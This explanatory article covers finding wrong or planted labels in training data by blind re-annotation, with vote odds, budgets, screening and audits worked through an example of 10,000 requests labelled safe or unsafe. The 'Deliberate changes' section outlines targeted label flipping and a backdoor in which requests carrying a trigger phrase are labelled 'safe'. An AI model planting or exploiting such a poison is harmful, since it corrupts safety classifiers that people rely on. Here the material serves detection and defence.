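# Detecting mislabelled and poisoned training examples by repeated independent re-annotation

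## What are mislabelled and poisoned examples, and what is re-annotation?

A mislabelled training example is an item in a machine-learning dataset whose attached answer, or label, is wrong. A poisoned example is one that somebody planted or altered to change what a model learns. Re-annotation means labelling doubtful examples again to look for both kinds. People or AI models do the labelling, and the dataset's maintainers use the new labels to decide which old ones to keep.

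In supervised learning, a model learns from pairs of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give for that input. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the textbook example of animal pictures, each labelled "cat" or "dog". Training searches the rules the model could follow for one whose answers disagree with the labels as rarely as possible. This search does not distinguish right labels from wrong ones, so every wrong label pulls it a little towards a wrong rule.

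Labels come from annotators, who may be paid crowd workers, experts or AI models, and large datasets often mix them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a dataset in which ordinary human annotators judged some of the conversations and experts judged the safety comparisons. The labels for another part came from the behaviour of Reddit users, and the language model GPT-4 labelled the largest part (about 340,000 examples).

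Most of that mixture is preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Annotators often rank several responses at once, and as *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) explains, the ranking then breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so ranking four responses yields six labels. One careless ranking can therefore put several wrong labels into the data. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

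### How common wrong labels are

Even datasets that researchers treat as reference standards contain errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average label error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular datasets, and correcting those labels changed the ranking of the models. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 5% for real datasets in general, and notes that labels from language models contain errors too.

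Label errors seem somewhat more common in safety data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, examined eleven datasets that developers can use to train harmless language models. Their algorithm, which compares each label with the labels of similar texts, found errors in 6.16% of labels on average, from about 2% in the cleanest dataset to about 15% in the noisiest. These figures are estimates, because people did not check every error the algorithm reported. In one mislabelled example, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, the assistant answers that there is no legal way to do it, and the exchange is labelled "unsafe". An annotator could easily have chosen that label by judging only the question. In another, the assistant lists insults for French people, and the exchange is labelled "safe".

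Estimates of the share of wrong preference labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 3.58% in HelpSteer and 38.97% in HH-RLHF, both human-labelled datasets. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a figure near 39%, since labelling at random would produce only 50%. Part of it is probably disagreement about taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some comparisons have no single correct answer, because one user likes a detailed response that another finds too long. Re-annotation cannot settle whether such a label is wrong, since there may be no standard to judge it by.

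A simpler case to calculate with is a dataset of 10,000 user requests, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe". We assume that every request has a true answer and that 1,000 of the labels are wrong, but nobody knows which. This 10% error rate is within the range that Zhu and colleagues found. We also assume that each re-annotator is right 80% of the time.

### How a label goes wrong

The mildest kind of error is the random slip. An annotator clicks the wrong button or loses concentration, and any request is as likely to suffer as any other. Models can cope with a surprising amount of this. Let η be the chance that a label is flipped, and let e be the share of inputs on which some candidate rule gives the wrong answer. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at the rate

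e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

When η is 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 5% of inputs disagrees with 14%. Diochnos shows that the better rule disagrees with fewer labels in expectation for any η below one half, so a learner can make up for random labelling errors with more data.

Other errors come from confusion between particular classes. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of crowd workers who systematically mix up similar classes when sorting images. With only two classes, an annotator who confuses them this way mislabels one more often than the other. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted a statistical model to the judgements of five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. They estimated that one dentist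 recognised 99% of the healthy teeth but only 41% of the decayed ones, while another recognised 69% of the healthy teeth and 91% of the decayed. Among the 10,000 requests, a similar annotator might mark every request containing the word "kill" as unsafe, including a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process.

Errors can also be concentrated in hard examples. A blurry X-ray gets more wrong labels than a sharp one, and a request on the border of the safety policy gets more than a request for a cake recipe. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) says that random slips are probably easy to fix and that errors on hard examples are harder. One reason is that whatever confused the first annotator can also confuse the second. A re-annotator who is right 80% of the time overall may be close to guessing on the requests that most need a second look.

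The technical literature names these categories inconsistently. Noise "completely at random" always means random slips. In the calibration paper, noise "not at random" means errors that depend on the example's content, whereas Diochnos uses the phrase only for errors that an adversary chooses.

### Deliberate changes

Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from accidental noise, where chance determines which examples are open to corruption, while a poisoner can make a limited number of changes and chooses where to make them. That choice matters more than the number of changes. Suppose that 1,500 of the 10,000 requests ask for help breaking into other people's accounts, and all of them are unsafe. Random slips at 10% would mislabel about 150 of these, and the model would still learn from a large majority of correct labels. An attacker who flips 800 of the 1,500 labels leaves a majority of wrong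 ones, so the model learns that such requests are safe, even though random slips would have produced more wrong labels across the whole dataset (about 1,000). Diochnos analyses a mathematical version of this attack, in which flipping just over half the labels in well-chosen groups of inputs makes every best-fitting rule a bad one.

Changing only the label, as in this case, is called a label flip. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also describes attacks that change the content and keep the original label, and attacks that change both. Many attacks that change both aim to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker might add a few hundred dangerous requests that contain the same odd phrase and are labelled "safe". The trained model would then classify ordinary requests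 correctly but label any request containing the phrase "safe". A new label can contradict a flipped one, but any honest annotator would confirm the labels of some poisoned examples.

### Re-annotation, step by step

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick the suspects. A suspect example is one for which something suggests a wrong label: a trained model predicts a different answer, similar examples have different labels, or the example comes from a doubtful source.
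2. Collect fresh labels, blind. Several annotators label each suspect, and none of them sees the existing label or anyone else's answer. An annotator who knows that the label is "safe" may simply go along with it, and agreement of that sort adds little evidence.
3. Combine the answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. More careful ones give more weight to annotators with higher reliability, which is how often an annotator is right.
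4. Decide. A disagreement rule turns the combined answers into an action: keep the old label, correct it, discard the example, or defer it to an expert for a final decision, which is known as adjudication.
5. Retrain the model on the repaired dataset.

Real projects follow this outline loosely. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) repaired two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. The project used a language model to help choose which items people should relabel. The annotators didn't see the outputs of the models being evaluated, which keeps the corrections from favouring one model's way of reasoning. Full blindness also requires hiding the old label. The project relied on the language model to help select items because such models had been observed to rarely flag a correct translation as wrong. The paper recommends rechecking this on a small sample before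 using the method on other data.

In an older experiment, re-annotation caught a mislabelled example. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had ten online workers label each of 177 passages containing the word "president" as referring to the head of a company, a foreign country or the United States. The majority vote matched the experts' label on every passage but one, which was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The expert annotation had labelled him the head of a company, and the workers correctly voted nine to one against that label.

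Re-annotation resembles the older practice of collecting several labels for every example when first building a dataset. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, call this round-robin repeated labelling and describe it as the usual strategy of their day. It costs more than re-annotating only the suspect examples. Zhu and colleagues calculate the cost for Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with seven kinds of label. At 1.5 cents per judgement, ten judgements for each label on each comment would have cost roughly two million dollars. Five labels for each of the 10,000 requests would take 50,000 judgements, whereas five new labels for each of 2,000 suspects would take 10,000. Re-annotation also starts with an existing label, often from an annotator nobody knows anything about, and the question is whether the new answers are strong enough to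 overturn it.

### Origins

The statistical side of the subject began in medicine. Clinicians make mistakes in patient records, and there is usually no answer key to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The data, which Pullin and colleagues reanalysed, came from anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded every patient three times, several weeks apart.

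Repeated labelling became cheap in the 2000s, when online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk began to match small tasks with paid workers. Snow and colleagues bought 7,000 ratings of the emotions in news headlines for two dollars. On average, the pooled ratings of four workers were enough to match a single expert, although for fear even ten workers fell short. Since then, people have also begun using language models as annotators.

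### Measuring success

Three quantities describe how well re-annotation works, and a simplified version of the procedure is enough to define them. Suppose one re-annotator labels all 10,000 requests blind, has an 80% chance of labelling each one correctly, and flags every original label that differs from the new one.

| | Existing label wrong | Existing label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-annotator disagrees (flagged) | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
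| Re-annotator agrees | 200 | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 800 out of 2,600, or 31%. The other 1,800 flags are false alarms, so changing every flagged label would increase the number of errors in the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000.

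The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of wrong labels among the examples under review before re-annotation. Here it is 10%, so right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and even a modest error rate on the right ones produces many false alarms. Reviewing only suspect examples raises the base rate. If an earlier check narrows the review to 2,000 requests, of which 600 have wrong labels, the base rate is 30%. The same re-annotator then flags 480 wrong labels and 280 right ones, for a precision of 63%. Recall over the whole dataset drops to 48%, because 400 of the wrong labels are never reviewed and the re-annotator misses another 120.

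## How much do a few more labels prove about one example?

In the running example, if one fresh label contradicts the old one, there is only a 31% chance that the old one is wrong. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much further votes raise or lower that chance. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that a given label is wrong.

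Take a request labelled "safe" and an annotator who is right with probability p. If the label is wrong, the annotator disagrees with it with probability p. If the label is right, the annotator disagrees only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. So a vote against the label is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. A vote for the label divides the odds by the same ratio. If the annotators err independently, the factors simply multiply:

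odds that the label is wrong = b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))ᵐ

Here b is the base rate and m is the margin, the number of votes against the label minus the number for it. At p = 0.8, each additional vote of margin multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by 4. With b = 0.1, a 2–1 vote against the label gives odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. A 3–0 vote gives 64/9, or 88%.

Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. A 2–1 or 11–10 vote against the label is exactly as strong evidence of an error as a single dissenting label. The table gives the chance that the label is wrong when p = 0.8.

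| Margin against the label | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no votes, or a tie) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 (such as 2–1) | 31% | 63% | 80% |
| 2 (such as 2–0) | 64% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 (such as 3–0) | 88% | 96% | 98.5% |
| 4 (such as 4–0) | 97% | 99% | 99.6% |

A bare majority can therefore be weak evidence. Suppose that three annotators label all 10,000 requests blind. Of the 1,000 wrong labels, 512 get a 3–0 vote against them and 384 get a 2–1 vote. Of the 9,000 right labels, 72 get a 3–0 vote against them and 864 get a 2–1 vote. Maintainers who follow every majority fix 896 labels and spoil 936, so after buying 30,000 new labels they have a slightly worse dataset than before. If they change only the labels that all three annotators reject, they fix 512 and spoil 72, and the number of errors falls from 1,000 to 560. (Where to draw the line also depends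 on what each kind of mistake costs, which a later section covers.)

The share of votes a label receives is a poor guide to how likely it is to be correct. Sheng and colleagues compare two cases with annotators who are right 60% of the time and two equally common classes. Three identical labels are right only 77% of the time. With a split of 600 to 400, the majority label is practically certain to be right because it leads by 200 votes.

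### Where the base rate comes from

Maintainers know neither p nor b at the start. A later section explains how to estimate p. Given p, one round of blind labels is enough to estimate b. If the new labels disagree with a share D of the old ones, then D = bp + (1 − b)(1 − p), and so b = (D − 1 + p)/(2p − 1). In the running example, p is 80% and D is 26%, which gives the correct base rate of 10%. The estimate is fairly sensitive to p, though. Maintainers who believe p is 78% would get a base rate of 7%, and those who believe it is 82% would get 12.5%.

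Using one base rate for the whole dataset can also mislead, because errors are concentrated in the rarer label. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests are truly unsafe and random slips flip 10% of all labels. Then 2,600 requests are labelled "unsafe", and 800 of those labels (31%) are wrong. Of the 7,400 "safe" labels, only 200 (3%) are wrong. After a 3–0 vote against the label, the chance that it is wrong is 97% for an "unsafe" label but only 64% for a "safe" one.

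Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, tested whether this matters in practice by comparing two ways of scoring how uncertain an example's label is, one of which takes into account each class's share of the data. The paper is the working version of a 2014 journal article that extends the 2008 study. On two datasets where only 6% to 8% of the examples were positive, using the class shares to choose examples for relabelling produced better labels. On more balanced data it made little difference. The shares don't have to be known beforehand. The method starts from a guess, computes each example's probability of being positive, takes the average as the new guess, and repeats.

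### The majority-vote theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to a 1785 result by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form. If voters choose between two options, are right independently of one another, and each have the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows through odd sizes and approaches 1. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three of them, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. With annotators who are right 60% of the time, the figures are 65%, 68% and 75%.

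The theorem considers only the new votes, not the old label, which is why following every majority in the earlier example achieved nothing. A majority of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, and the existing labels were already right 90% of the time.

When annotators are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. In the odds formula, p/(1 − p) is then less than 1, so a vote against a label is evidence in its favour. Someone who knew that p was 40% could invert every answer, but p can't be learned from the votes alone. Goodin points out in an article on Condorcet's theorem and democracy that a large electorate that splits 60 to 40 could have an average accuracy of 60% or of 40%, and that telling which requires evidence other than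 the vote.

Few annotators do worse than a coin toss overall, but many do on some kinds of example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are usually right can still get most cases of a misleading kind wrong. Annotators who mark every request containing the word "kill" as unsafe will mislabel the programmer's question about a frozen process nearly every time, and adding more of these annotators makes a wrong majority more likely.

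Uneven difficulty weakens the theorem's guarantee even when accuracy never falls below one half. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that if accuracy varies between examples, putting the average accuracy into the majority formula can only overstate the quality of the result. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on two thirds of the examples and 50% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only 83% of the time, not 90%. The extra votes mostly confirm answers that were already likely to be right. Errors that annotators share for other reasons reduce accuracy further, and a separate section covers them.

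### More than two classes

When annotators choose among four categories of request instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the winner is the category with the most votes, even without a majority. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extend Condorcet's theorem to such votes. The accuracy condition is weaker, because annotators need only choose the right category more often than any particular wrong one. With four categories, 40% accuracy can be enough if the errors are spread evenly over the other three.

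Agreement between annotators is also stronger evidence with four classes than with two. Two annotators who both err must give the same wrong answer when there are only two classes, but they will often give different ones when there are four. If errors are spread evenly and the base rate is 10%, two fresh labels that name the same new category leave an 84% chance that the old label is wrong with four classes, compared with 64% with two.

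This result depends heavily on errors being spread evenly across the wrong classes. If annotators confuse "self-harm" and "violence" but nothing else, the two-class case applies to any example of either one. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) gives the general formula. Each possible true class's share of the data is multiplied by the probability that each annotator would give the observed label if that class were the true one, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. This requires a table of error rates for each annotator. For a set of images with 1,000 classes, a full table would have a million entries per worker, so the paper's simulated workers confuse any image with at most a handful of classes.

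### Should the original label count as a vote?

Some relabelling schemes give the old label the same weight as each new one. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, bought two more labels for each suspect example and took the majority of the three.

The odds formula already counts the old label through the base rate. If the two classes are equally common, a base rate of 10% is equivalent to a vote for the old label from an annotator who is right 90% of the time. That vote changes the odds by a factor of 9, compared with 4 for each new vote. Adding the old label to the tally would count the same evidence twice. A 3–0 vote against it would become 3–1, and the probability that it is wrong would fall from 88% to 64%.

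Giving the old label the same vote as each new one is correct only if old labels are exactly as accurate as new ones, and among suspect examples they usually aren't. On one task that Chen and colleagues studied, 57% of the labels picked by their preferred selection method were wrong. In a two-class task with that error rate, if two new annotators disagree, the old label is still more likely wrong than right, but an equal vote would keep it by 2–1.

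The case against counting the original label as a vote is strongest when an attacker may have planted it, because the attacker would have chosen it for being wrong. If the original label votes alongside two new annotators, a flipped label survives whenever either annotator makes a mistake, which happens 36% of the time. If three new annotators vote and the original label doesn't count, a flipped label survives 10% of the time, but 10% of correct labels are also overturned, instead of 4%.

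Even when the old label is left out of the tally, a low base rate can still favour it. In the attack described earlier, somebody flipped 800 of the labels on 1,500 requests for help breaking into accounts. If these are the only errors, the base rate over all 10,000 requests is 8%, and a 2–1 vote against one of the flipped labels seems to leave a 26% chance that it is wrong, even though every "safe" label in that group is wrong. When maintainers suspect that labels were planted, they should use a base rate for the particular source or topic. If they have no idea what that rate is, 50% is a reasonable choice, because the odds then start at 1 and the result depends only on the fresh votes.

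### More labels or more examples?

Maintainers can spend money on another label for an existing example or on a new example. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice with twelve two-class datasets. They treated the published labels as the truth and simulated annotators who each gave the true label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. They trained decision trees on the simulated labels, tested them on examples with correct labels, and averaged the results over ten runs.

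Relabelling existing examples and labelling new ones each worked better under some conditions. In the paper's mushroom dataset, with 100 mushrooms and annotators who were right 60% of the time, extra labels for the same mushrooms improved the model more than new mushrooms did. With 50 mushrooms and annotators who were right 80% of the time, new mushrooms were better, because a few rounds of relabelling made nearly all 50 labels correct and a model can learn only so much from 50 examples. In general, new examples help more while the model's accuracy is still rising steeply with the number of examples, and cleaner labels help more once that curve flattens.

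The price of an example matters too. If obtaining an example costs three times as much as labelling it, an example with five labels costs 8 units and an example with one label costs 4, so relabelling halves the number of examples a fixed budget can buy. When annotators are right 60% of the time, relabelling raises the share of correct labels from 60% to 68%. It did better on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the twelfth, and its average advantage grew as examples became more expensive relative to labels.

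These simulated annotators erred independently and at the same fixed rate on every example, which is about as favourable to repeated labelling as a simulation can be. Most later work with neural networks favours labelling more examples instead. Chen and colleagues used real crowd labels on four language tasks, with a total of 12,000 labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once beat labelling 4,000 examples three times for every task and model they tried, by between one and two points on average. Their own scheme, which labels 10,000 examples once and uses the other 2,000 labels to recheck 1,000 suspects, beat single labelling by 0.1 to 0.7 points, no more than the variation between training runs. The gain does seem to come from choosing the right examples, since relabelling 1,000 random ones gave worse results than not relabelling at all.

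Khetan and colleagues explain part of the difference. Repeated labels also show which annotators are unreliable, but their algorithm can estimate this from single labels by checking how often each annotator disagrees with the model in training. Under their theory, one label per example is then the better choice when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. This threshold is cautious because it comes from an upper bound on the error, and in their experiments single labels gave better results even at much lower annotator accuracy. With a standard method of estimating reliability, some repetition still helped. The best balance between labelling more examples and repeating labels therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the annotators.

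Dorner and Hardt prove that, when a test set is used to find the better of two classifiers with a fixed number of labels, one label per example is best if that number is large enough. If labels are right with probability q, the measured gap between the classifiers is 2q − 1 times the true gap. Taking a majority of three labels multiplies that factor by at most 1.5, while using the same number of labels on three times as many examples makes the comparison more precise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The result can fail if unlabelled examples are expensive or if the label errors favour the worse classifier.

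Label quality still matters when data is plentiful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on millions of preference pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs gave steady gains. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a similar pattern for language models, with good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents. It was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with up to $1,024, and only good labels above that. Both results fit the comparison of slopes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026) found that a pool of 2,818 noisy examples was about as useful as 1,100 clean ones.

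Some methods decide, one label at a time, whether to label a new example or relabel an old one. *ActiveLab* (2023) scores both kinds on the same scale. It picks a new example when the existing labels match the trained model's predictions, and an old one when the model's confident prediction differs from that example's only label. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods which relabel in this way tend to beat those that rely on the single best annotator. Stopping early also saves money. In the running example, two votes in favour of a label leave a 0.7% chance that it is wrong, so a third is hardly worth buying. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) applied a confidence-based stopping rule to simulated annotators, and the same budget covered about 50% more examples in one setting and 23% more in another.

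In an existing dataset, the choice of which examples to relabel can matter more than any of this. Suppose the maintainers of the 10,000 requests can collect 10,000 new labels. One new label for each request achieves nothing, because even when it differs from the old label, the old label is still more likely right than wrong. If they instead collect five labels for each of 2,000 suspect requests, 600 of which are mislabelled, a simple majority vote fixes 565 labels and spoils 81 correct ones, which cuts the errors in the dataset from 1,000 to 516.

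## Which examples should be re-annotated when the budget is limited?

Re-annotating all 10,000 requests three times would take 30,000 new labels. Suppose the maintainers first run an automatic screen, for instance a trained model that flags every label it gives a low probability. The screen flags 1,500 requests, including 700 of the 1,000 with wrong labels. Re-annotating only the flagged requests three times takes 4,500 new labels, and the base rate of wrong labels among the requests under review rises from 10% to 47%.

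The higher base rate of errors among the suspects matters even more than the saving. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong 10.4% of the time, so adopting it leaves 10.4% of labels wrong in any group. Among the suspects, this cuts the number of errors from 700 to 156. Only 300 (3.5%) of the other 8,500 requests are mislabelled to begin with, and the same vote would raise that number to 884. Maintainers who relabel only the suspects finish with 456 errors in the whole dataset, at 15% of the cost of relabelling everything.

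The number of errors removed per new label falls quickly as re-annotation extends to less suspicious requests. Suppose the next 1,500 most suspicious requests contain 150 wrong labels. Replacing their labels with the majority vote would not reduce the number of errors. Changing only the labels that all three annotators reject would correct 77 and spoil 11, a net reduction of 66 errors. That is about 68 new labels for each error removed, compared with 8 in the first batch. In the first batch, the maintainers could also request a third label only when the first two disagree, which would leave every majority unchanged and reduce the number of new labels from 4,500 to about 3,480.

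All of this assumes that annotators are also right 80% of the time on suspects, which are often the harder examples. If they were right only 70% of the time, the majority vote would leave 324 errors among the suspects instead of 156.

### What the screen misses

The 300 wrong labels outside the suspect group stay in the dataset, however carefully annotators re-annotate the group itself. The maintainers also can't tell how many wrong labels remain outside it, because they have checked only the examples the screen flagged.

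The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of errors. In the running example, the screen flags 15% of the labels when 10% are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports fewer flags than errors on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web. In that set, 19.2% of the labels are wrong, but the paper's screen flagged 13.1% with one model and 9.3% with another. Only about three quarters of those flags were correct, so the screen found roughly half of the errors with the first model and under two fifths with the second.

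Checking only the flagged examples doesn't reveal the wrong labels that a screen missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines a language model that had sorted 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements into remote and non-remote jobs. Nearly all the jobs that the model labelled "remote" really were remote, so a check on those jobs would have found few errors. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. As a result, an analysis based on the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Similarly, a screen for wrong labels can catch mislabelled requests with crude wording but miss the polite ones, in which case a model trained on the cleaned dataset will still learn the wrong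 rule for polite requests.

The remedy is to also check a random sample of the unflagged examples. Suppose an expert checks 400 of the 8,500 unflagged requests and finds 14 wrong labels, or 3.5%. At that rate, there are about 300 missed errors among the 8,500, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 180 to 490. If the expert finds none, the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 0.75%, or 64 wrong labels.

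Whoever does this check has to be much more accurate than the re-annotators. One annotator who is right 80% of the time would disagree with about 88 of the 400 labels, and 77 of those labels would be correct. The formula that converts a disagreement rate into a base rate corrects for these false alarms, but with only 400 labels its estimate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is too large to measure a rate of 3.5%.

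Re-annotation can sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as the error estimate is weighted to account for it. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which language-model reviewers agreed on 1,400 tasks. A blind review then covered 90 of these, sampling more heavily from groups where the models had reported problems. It found two wrong verdicts, both among the 25 tasks drawn from a group of 149. Weighting by group size gives an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong verdicts, compared with an unweighted rate of 2.2% (2 in 90). The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, since the groups without an observed error may still contain some.

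When the aim is to estimate the total number of errors, a standard rule is to divide expert checks between groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate expected in that group. In the running example, about a third of the checks should go to the 1,500 suspects and two thirds to the rest.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) introduces an auditing method that is based on this rule and updates the expected error rates as results come in. The method also spreads some checks over all the groups, so that every example has some chance of selection, and weights each finding by the inverse of that chance. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the expected error rates are wrong. On 33,403 animal labels from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points,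 while an earlier method that also lets the auditor stop at any time needed 4,021.

The method can also prioritise the errors that matter most. In the Kenyan case, labelling cattle as lions inflates a biodiversity score on which payments depend, while confusing two common species hardly changes it. Maintainers of safety data might prioritise re-annotating examples labelled "safe", if labelling an unsafe request "safe" does more harm than labelling a safe one "unsafe".

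Consistent errors are the hardest for a screen to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of all 400,000 labels in a standard collection of scanned documents, which took seven student volunteers about two years. The review found that 10.5% of all labels and 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong. Most of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" that could be given a new label were memos. A model trained on such data learns to label memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels and a screen based on those predictions misses the errors. The collection also contains multiple copies of a page with only a notice that the image is not available online, and most are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test set.

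A random sample does much better on errors of this kind, because it doesn't depend on a model's predictions. Larson and colleagues had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 16,000 training documents. The full review of all 320,000 training documents found a rate of 9.0%. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline documents and notice patterns that a sample doesn't show. The sample's estimate was still within one percentage point of the full review's, and it required reviewing only a twentieth as many documents.

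### Active label cleaning

The order of review also matters, because the money may run out partway through the list. The simplest approach is to start with the labels most likely to be wrong. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, a 2023 paper on an industrial annotation programme, found that catching 80% of the errors in music-streaming tasks took about 3,000 checks in this order, compared with about 5,000 in random order.

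Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, proposed an iterative procedure that also takes into account how many labels each example is likely to need when ordering examples for re-annotation.

1. Train a model on the existing labels, preferably with a method that limits the damage from wrong ones.
2. Score every example and take the one with the highest score.
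3. Collect labels for it from different annotators until one class has more votes than any other, counting the original label as a vote.
4. Set the example aside, retrain the model from time to time, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score is the cross-entropy of the existing label minus the entropy of the model's prediction. For an example with one label, the cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the model's probability for that label, so it is large when the label looks wrong. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the model's probability for each class, and it is large when the prediction is uncertain.

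Suppose two requests are labelled "fraud" and the model gives that label a probability of 5% for each, so both have a cross-entropy of 3.00. For the first request, the model puts the other 95% on "violence", so the entropy is 0.20 and the score (cross-entropy minus entropy) is 2.80. For the second, it splits the 95% over three categories (35%, 30% and 30%), so the entropy is 1.24 and the score is 1.76. Annotators see the clear case first, because a couple of votes will probably settle it, while the ambiguous one could need many.

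With two classes and one label per example, subtracting the entropy barely changes the ranking. The score simplifies to (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q), which falls steadily until q reaches about 78%, so it ranks doubtful labels in the same order as cross-entropy alone. This probably explains why Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term had less effect on their two-class dataset, where they left it out.

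The stopping rule needs few labels because a review ends as soon as one new label matches the old one. In the running example, reviewing the 1,500 suspects this way would take about 2,220 labels. But 36% of the wrong labels would remain, and the dataset would have 584 errors instead of the 456 left by a decision based on three fresh votes. The rule uses slightly fewer labels per error removed (5.3 against 6.4), so it suits maintainers who have more suspects than their budget lets them review.

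Bernhardt and colleagues tested the procedure by simulation on two datasets. CIFAR10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 51 human labels for each photograph. The simulation drew each new label from the ones people had given that photograph, so confusing pictures produced more mistakes and needed more votes to settle. NoisyCXR has 26,684 chest X-rays. It uses radiologists' judgements about signs of pneumonia as the true labels, and it also has a noisier set based largely on automatic extraction from medical records. The simulations started with 15% of labels wrong on CIFAR10H and about 13% on NoisyCXR.

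Ranking examples with an ordinary neural network took 2.5 times fewer new labels than random order to reach 90% correct labels on CIFAR10H, and 3 times fewer on NoisyCXR. That target is modest because it requires removing only a third of the errors in CIFAR10H and about a fifth in NoisyCXR, and the easiest errors come first.

Better labels also improved the models trained on them. With 30% of the CIFAR10H labels wrong, a network reached 64.1% accuracy. Relabelling about a third of the training images raised that to 68.4%, compared with 73.6% for clean labels. The benefit for choosing between models was less clear. On a validation set with 40% wrong labels, the worse of two models scored higher. Relabelling 10% of the set put the better model ahead, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

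This kind of ranking works less well for rare classes. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain that a model often fits rare classes poorly, so their correct labels look like errors. They adapted active label cleaning to a single annotator and tested it on medical images with 40% to 80% of labels wrong, but relabelling brought no further improvement. Their own method also takes into account how much the model's response to an example fluctuates during training. On skin images with half the labels wrong, it matched the results of a fully clean dataset after relabelling 3,936 of 17,731 examples, although the simulated expert never made a mistake.

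### Counting the labels an example already has

Unlike the active label cleaning score, the *ActiveLab* score depends on how many labels an example already has and who gave them. It is a weighted average of several estimates of the probability that the current consensus label is right. One estimate comes from the trained model, and one comes from each annotator who labelled the example, with more weight for those who usually agree with other annotators. The last estimate is always 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This constant lowers the average, and its effect is largest when the example has few labels. The example with the lowest score gets the next label.

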